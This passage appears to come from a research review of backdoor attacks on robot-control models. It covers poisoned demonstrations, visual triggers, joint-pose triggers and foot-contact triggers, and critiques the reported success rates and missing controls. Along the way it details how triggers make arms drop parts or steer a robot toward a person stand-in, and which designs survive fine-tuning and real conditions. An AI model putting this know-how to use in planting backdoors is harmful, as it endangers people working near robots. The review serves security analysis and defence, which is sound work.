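The target success rate ranged from 40% to 70% across tasks, but the difference between 8 and 14 successes in 20 runs could be due to chance. The tasks also ranked differently in simulation, where the attack did best on the object tasks and worst on the long ones. On the real arm, the two-step task had the highest target rate and by far the lowest clean success rate, apparently because putting one cup on a plate was easier for the arm than completing both steps of its proper task.

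### What two poisoned demonstrations can and can't do

The researchers used few poisoned demonstrations, but they also controlled training. They kept the updates from clean and poisoned demonstrations in separate sets of add-on weights, then merged both into the model. In simulation, two older attacks that used ordinary mixed training with the same share of poisoned data reached only 13.9% and 16.6% with π0.5. The 57.5% result therefore may not hold for someone who can only slip two recordings per task into a customer's dataset.

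Optimizing the simulated trigger's texture, size and position raised target success from 20.4% to 86.4% with OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA. The real trigger may also have lacked this advantage. For the real arm, the paper mentions only an additional blue cup and doesn't explain how anyone would have given it an optimized texture. If the cup was plain, the real test provides no evidence that optimized textures still work on physical objects.

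If the trigger was a plain cup, 57.5% would also be surprisingly high compared with the 20.4% for an unoptimized trigger in the other test. The difference may come partly from the models used and partly from the number of poisoned demonstrations per task. The OpenVLA-OFT test used five poisoned demonstrations covering five of ten tasks, while the real-arm test used two for every task.

The simulated backdoor carried over to tasks without any poisoned examples. Target success was 86.4% over all ten tasks, so even if the attack never failed in the five poisoned tasks, it must have succeeded in at least about 73% of runs in the other five. The real arm was not tested on any unpoisoned task. Adding one would show whether a backdoor on a real arm can affect tasks that the attacker never recorded.

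### Single motions and sustained trajectories

Dropping a part takes one wrong command at roughly the right time, but putting a cup on a plate takes the five stages described earlier, from reaching the cup to leaving it stable. If each stage succeeded 90% of the time, the same rate at which the industrial arms dropped their part, the whole task would succeed in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs. That is close to the PiPER's 57.5%, but the PiPER study doesn't report success for each stage on the real arm, so the match may be a coincidence.

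The small errors of behaviour cloning also build up more over a long motion. The gripper can hide the cup from the camera while holding it, whereas an object at the edge of the table stays visible. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect triggers on the handled objects or on the arm itself to be less reliable.

*AttackVLA* directly compares the two kinds of attack on the same model, with the opposite result. TabVLA, an older attack, makes the gripper open when a trigger appears. With π0-fast and a visual trigger, its attack success rate in simulation was 94%, about twice BackdoorVLA's. On the Franka arm, TabVLA's rate was only 20%.

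| Attacker's goal | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a part (Zhang and colleagues) | – | 36 of 40 |
| Miss a grasp (*FlowHijack*) | 82% or 89%, depending on the type of trigger | Not given |
| Open the gripper (TabVLA in *AttackVLA*) | 94% | 20% |
| Move the chicken (BackdoorVLA in *AttackVLA*) | 48% for similar tasks | 50% |
| Put a cup on a plate (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*) | 80% | 46 of 80 |

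The scoring rule may explain part of TabVLA's low rate. *AttackVLA* counts a TabVLA run as a success if the arm stays still throughout, but its picture of the real attack shows the arm carrying the chicken partway and then dropping it. A strict scorer would count that run as a failure. TabVLA also had only the blue cube as a trigger on the real arm, while BackdoorVLA had the cube and the code word. In simulation, TabVLA's visual trigger was a red dot inserted into the image rather than a physical object.

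The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence against the idea that single motions are easier to trigger. The results from the industrial arms are stronger evidence for it, although those attackers poisoned 10% of the demonstrations instead of 1% or 4%.

### After further training on clean demonstrations

Customers who install an arm in a new workspace will often train the policy further on local demonstrations. This weakened the backdoors but didn't remove them. With OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, 5,000 further steps on clean data reduced target success from 86.4% to 73.4%. Clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the loss was probably a general decline in skill. For *FlowHijack*, 10,000 further steps reduced the disruption rate from 100% to 67.7% on one group of simulated tasks without harming clean success.

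Only Zhang and colleagues tested on hardware whether the backdoor survives further clean training, using three levels of training on the sorting task. With the trigger present, the arm still dropped the screw in four, four and three of five runs, and it never completed the proper task. All of these tests used clean demonstrations of tasks the policy already performed. Moving the camera or changing the table at the same time would also alter the trigger's appearance, and that change combined with the clean training could weaken the backdoor more than either does alone.

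### Which changes in light, viewpoint and distance were tested

The four studies of poisoned arm policies report no hardware ASR under deliberately changed lighting, camera angle or distance. The variations they did test were in simulation:

| Study | Variation tested in simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *FlowHijack* | Cup moved to two other places | At least 95% |
| *AttackVLA* | Cup, wine bottle or popcorn container as the trigger | 98.9% to 100% |
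| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Image compression | Target success fell from 86.4% to 75.2% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Slight blur | Target success fell from 86.4% to 72.6% |

*AttackVLA*'s results for different objects show that several objects can serve as triggers, but not that a backdoor trained on one object responds to another. Compression and blur also lowered the clean success rate, by about three and four points respectively, so a small part of the drop in attack success may be unrelated to the trigger. *State Backdoor* avoids most camera effects by using the arm's starting pose as the trigger.

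Only TrojanRobot reports real-image results for changes of viewpoint, and it got them by running photographs through its basic module, not by running the arm. The module responded correctly to the trigger in about 42% of photographs when the camera was within 15 degrees of facing the table head-on. The rate was 30% between 30 and 45 degrees and zero between 60 and 75 degrees, where a flat CD looks between half and a quarter as tall as it is wide. Photographs without the trigger caused no errors at any angle.

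Wang and colleagues also changed the camera. The module responded to 38% of triggered photographs taken with the phone that had taken its training images, and to 32% and 22% of those taken with cameras mounted on two robot arms. The reported averages and spreads suggest that the test set had about 20 triggered photographs for each camera and range of angles. With so few photographs, the differences between cameras could easily be due to chance, but the fall from about eight responses to none at steep angles probably is not.

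The trigger in that test was a flat disc, and the module that detected it performed poorly even under good conditions. A blue cup keeps more of its shape than a disc when seen from the side, so a tilted camera might affect the PiPER's backdoor less. An evaluator could check this by repeating the 20 runs of one task with the camera tilted by 30 degrees, then again with the room lights dimmed. Each change would also need its own clean runs.

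## Triggers in the robot's own pose or contact state

The cups, cones and patches in the earlier experiments had to reach the policy through a camera. Many arm policies also receive the angle of every joint from sensors inside the arm, and an attacker can make a particular set of angles the trigger. Lighting, viewpoint, distance and objects in the way do not affect a joint reading. A person standing at the arm can also set the joint angles, whereas the attackers of the TurtleBot3 could not control the laser readings that arrived with each image.

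The angles still have to pass through a sensor, though, and somebody has to put the arm in the right pose.

### From the arm's pose to the policy's input

An encoder, a sensor that measures rotation in small steps, usually supplies the angle. The policy receives roughly

reading = true angle + calibration error + noise

The noise in joint-angle readings is small. An encoder with 4,096 steps per turn can distinguish angles 0.09 degrees apart. Calibration error, the gap between a joint's real zero position and the zero stored in software, can be a few degrees on a cheap arm that its owner calibrates by hand. It changes when someone recalibrates the arm or replaces a motor.

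Backlash is play between gear teeth. If the encoder is on the motor's side of the gears, the arm can rock slightly without changing the reading, so the policy receives the exact trigger value even when the gripper is a little out of place. If the encoder is on the joint itself, the reading includes the play.

A calibration error changes the angles the policy receives if someone sets the pose by lining the arm up with a mark on the table. If they instead move the arm until the software shows the right angles, the policy receives the same numbers as it would without the error.

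*State Backdoor*, the main study of pose triggers, doesn't report the size of its offset, which is the difference between the trigger pose and the usual starting pose. The following example therefore uses assumed values throughout. Suppose a small arm reaches 35 cm and returns its gripper to the same place with a typical error of 2 mm. As a rotation of the base joint, that error is

2 mm / 350 mm = 0.0057 radians, or about a third of a degree

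Suppose also that the backdoor fires once the base joint is more than halfway from its usual angle to the trigger angle. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ordinary starts would cross that point this often:

| Offset | Movement of the gripper | Ordinary starts past halfway | The same after a 3° calibration shift towards the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 6 mm | About 7% | Nearly all |
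| 5° | 3 cm | Almost none | About 93% |
| 20° | 12 cm | Almost none | Almost none |

Poor repeatability is a problem only when the trigger is a tiny offset on a low-cost arm. An industrial arm that repeats to 0.05 mm at a reach of 70 cm has an error of about 0.004 degrees, so even a 1-degree offset is more than 200 times larger. Calibration errors matter much more. If the trigger is a 5-degree offset, a 3-degree calibration shift could set off the backdoor at almost every start with no attacker present. A 3-degree shift the other way would make a trigger pose set by eye read as 2 degrees, and the backdoor would usually not fire. A larger offset avoids both problems but is easier for an operator to notice.

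### Five tasks on a low-cost arm

*State Backdoor* used an SO-101, a 3D-printable arm with six joints. Its tasks were to put a block in a bin, open a drawer, press a button, insert a peg and push a tennis ball. For each task, the researchers poisoned 10 of the 100 real-world demonstrations by pairing the trigger pose with the normal actions in reverse. A search program chose the pose, favouring small offsets that a stand-in model could still learn.

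They chose a pose because they consider visible triggers unreliable in real settings, where light, viewpoint, background and placement vary. They compared their attack with TrojanRobot and with BadVLA, an attack that uses a visible patch. The table shows their results averaged over five models and all tasks. In every case, any failed task counts as a successful attack.

| Attack | LIBERO simulation | Real SO-101 |
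|---|---|---|
| Pose trigger | 82.2% | 93.6% |
| BadVLA | 81.7% | 67.5% |
| TrojanRobot | 79.3% | 56.4% |

The three attacks had similar success rates in simulation, but only the pose attack kept its rate on the real arm, which fits the researchers' argument. However, this result depends on how they rebuilt the other two attacks. Visible triggers can also be reliable. Zhang and colleagues used common workshop objects as triggers and got the drop the attacker wanted in up to ten of ten runs on an xArm.

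The pose attack's disruption rates ranged from 89.5% to 98.3% across individual combinations of model and task. The backdoored policies also failed in about 11% of clean runs, which leaves a difference of about 83 percentage points between triggered and clean runs. Poisoning itself reduced clean performance only slightly, as unpoisoned policies failed in about 9% of clean runs.

The paper reports 100 trials per task, but 100 yes-or-no trials can't produce a rate of 98.3%. The researchers either ran more trials or averaged the results in a way they don't explain. Some simulated results are odd too. On the longest LIBERO tasks, for example, the backdoored version of ACT failed in 51.7% of clean runs but only 45.7% of triggered ones. Either the trigger had no effect there or the researchers calculated the rate differently.

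The reported experiments do not measure how far the pose can be off before the attack stops working, or how often ordinary starting poses trigger it. The high clean success rate shows only that the backdoor rarely fired from the starting poses in the clean runs.

### Whether an unpoisoned policy would fail too

A policy without a backdoor can still fail when the robot starts in an unfamiliar pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the starting joints of simulated arms by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, so about 6 to 29 degrees). Success rates fell from 94.2% to 6.6% for an unpoisoned π0 and from 76.5% to 4.1% for OpenVLA. None of the ten models tested succeeded in much more than half of these runs.

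The resulting failure rates, 93.4% and 95.9%, are almost the same as the 95.2% and 94.2% that *State Backdoor* reports for backdoored versions of the same two models on the real arm. Fei and colleagues worked in simulation, with a different arm and probably larger shifts, so the match doesn't prove that the backdoor did nothing. But because of the match, the hardware result needs a control that *State Backdoor* lacks, an unpoisoned policy starting from the trigger pose.

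Newer systems vary widely in how well they handle changed starting poses. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of standard tasks but 60.77% when the starting poses changed. The success rate of the model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) fell by 36.5 percentage points. But the system in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) succeeded in 94.1% of runs with changed poses, probably 16 of 17. A tester therefore can't use another model's results as the control.

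Other results suggest that the poisoning did have an effect. *State Backdoor* also tested SmolVLA, a small VLA model, poisoned with random actions instead of reversed ones. It failed in 71.0% of triggered runs on average, compared with 90.5% for reversed actions. If the pose alone had broken the policy, the two rates should have been similar.

The researchers also propose using a trigger pose to mark a dataset, so that its owner can recognise a model trained on it. They put the robot in several candidate poses and ranked the poses by how closely the model's response matched the planted behaviour. The true trigger pose came first in 97.3% of cases. A policy that reacted the same way to every unfamiliar pose couldn't produce that ranking. But they don't report how far apart the poses were, or how often the other candidates also produced the behaviour.

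*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* provides independent support by repeating the attack with SmolVLA on recordings from an SO-100, a closely related arm. SmolVLA predicted an action close to the attacker's chosen one in 86% of triggered frames from one dataset and 74% from another, compared with 1% of clean frames. A network can evidently learn to connect an offset in its joint readings with a chosen action. It is still unknown how much of the 93.6% on the real arm comes from this connection.

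### When the camera also records the pose

A workspace camera usually records the arm too, and a wrist camera moves with it, so changing the pose changes the images as well as the joint readings. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, studied this with unpoisoned policies for a simulated humanoid. From one starting pose, a policy reached for an apple on the left with its right hand 97.1% of the time. Blacking out the right wrist camera reduced this to 40.5%, although the unfamiliar input may itself have contributed to the drop.

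The robot's starting joint angles also affected which hand it used. Copying the angles of two right-arm joints from a better starting pose reduced wrong-hand attempts from 7 of 8 to 0 of 4. The reverse swap raised them from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7, while swapping two other joints changed almost nothing. Earlier training data had paired each starting pose with one side of the table, so ordinary data collection can tie a pose to an action much as an attacker would.

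In *State Backdoor*, the trigger may have depended on the camera when the model was OpenVLA. The standard OpenVLA takes no joint readings, according to *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, where the joint angles had to be written into the text instruction. *State Backdoor* describes no such change. If it used the standard model, the pose could have reached the model only through the image, so lighting and viewpoint would again affect whether the trigger fires.

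*State Backdoor* tests this dependence indirectly by compressing the images to 50% quality. Triggered runs still failed 86% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence that the trigger doesn't rely on images. But compression also made clean runs fail much more often, and the paper counts every failure as a successful attack, so the result can't show whether the trigger still worked.

### A trigger that disappears when the arm moves

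Unlike a printed patch, a starting pose is gone once the robot moves. *State Backdoor* gives the policy's input as the starting joint angles in one equation and the current angles in another. If the software keeps supplying the starting angles, the trigger lasts for the whole run. If it supplies the current angles, the attack depends mostly on the first prediction. That may be enough, because ACT in Cowling's tests carried out more than three seconds of motion per prediction, and the arm could end up somewhere that no clean demonstration covered. A log of the joint values given to the network would show which version the researchers tested.

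In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, software gives the policy the same joint values at every step, the run's starting angles plus the offset, regardless of the arm's real pose. Real encoders would report new angles once the arm moved. One of the study's attacks is meant to require both the pose and a faint checkerboard that software adds to every camera frame. The combination fired on 79% of recorded frames from a cube-sorting dataset and 43% from a pick-and-place dataset. On the pick-and-place dataset, part of the trigger alone fired in 46% of frames, so the policy had not learned to require both signals.

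The trigger's success rate also changed erratically with the amount of poisoning. On the pick-and-place frames, it was 41% with 10% of demonstrations poisoned, 15% with 15% poisoned, and 80% with 30% poisoned. The researchers scripted the DOFBOT's motions rather than running a trained policy with this trigger on hardware, so they did not measure a physical success rate.

### Who can set the pose

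*State Backdoor* assumes that the attacker is a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm and resets its joints. The same attacker must also have poisoned the training data. This is plausible for an insider, but it excludes a visitor, who could activate a visible trigger by leaving a cup on a table. *State Backdoor* responds that in a closed factory, placing a visible trigger would also need an insider's help.

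As a simple countermeasure, operators can have the control software drive the arm to a fixed home pose and check the readings before the policy takes over. To trigger the backdoor, the technician would then have to change the stored home pose, and the backdoor would fire at every start until someone noticed. Independent reference marks on the arm would also catch a false calibration.

Developers can also make the policy less dependent on joint readings. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) finds that policies on real robots rely too heavily on these readings. Removing them and using wide-angle wrist cameras raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height of the task changed. An attacker could still use the arm's appearance in the image as a trigger, but would then face the usual problems of a visible trigger. Developers can also vary the starting pose in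 clean demonstrations. Jung and Park increased the number of poses from two to eight, each paired with both sides of the table, and raised average success from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy without wrist cameras. Any poses near the trigger also act as harmless look-alikes and should weaken a backdoor.

A pose trigger thus replaces the physical gap with a different one. The new gap is probably smaller than for a printed patch when an insider sets the pose on the arm that supplied the training data and the calibration is the same. Nobody has measured the gap on a second arm with its own calibration.

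### Foot contact on a legged robot

*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) used the forces on a walking robot's feet to trigger a backdoor. The robot was a four-legged Unitree Go1, and the trigger was a patch of small stones or low spikes on the floor. The backdoor was in the robot's planner, a vision-language model that picks the next point to walk to, while separate software moves the legs. After the robot crossed the patch, the planner was supposed to send it towards a blue cylinder that stood in for a person.

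The whole experiment ran in the Gazebo simulator. Its success rates come from stored planner inputs, and the simulated walks are only demonstrations, with no measured success rate.

| Stored planner inputs | Chose the human stand-in |
|---|---|
| Robot on the patch | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Other contact disturbances, such as hitting a wall | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Normal walking | 1 of 80 (1.3%) |

The planner didn't treat every jolt as the trigger. The researchers had trained it on stops, collisions and unstable steps paired with harmless target points, much as training on look-alikes can narrow a visual trigger. They argue that the rate over a full crossing could exceed 76%, because the planner gets several chances to respond. By the same reasoning, ten independent disturbances, each with a 7.5% chance of a false alarm, would set off the backdoor at least once in 54% of cases.

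Even the 76% needs checking. The paper describes 124 examples of the robot on the patch and states that training used all of them, each repeated six times. The 80 test examples therefore either overlap with the training data or come from a collection the paper doesn't describe. The planner also receives a map, so it could have learned the patch's location in the room instead of what the robot sensed underfoot. Moving the patch to another part of the room would test this.

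Contact forces depend on the floor, the feet, the robot's load and its gait, though not on room light. Zhang, Obidov and Yang expect contact noise, delays and calibration errors on a real robot, but leave testing on one to future work. Even in simulation, their patch of stones could fail to produce the signal if the stones were too far apart, and could make the robot fall if they were too tightly packed or too tall. The gap between simulation and reality may therefore be at least as wide for a contact trigger as for a camera trigger.
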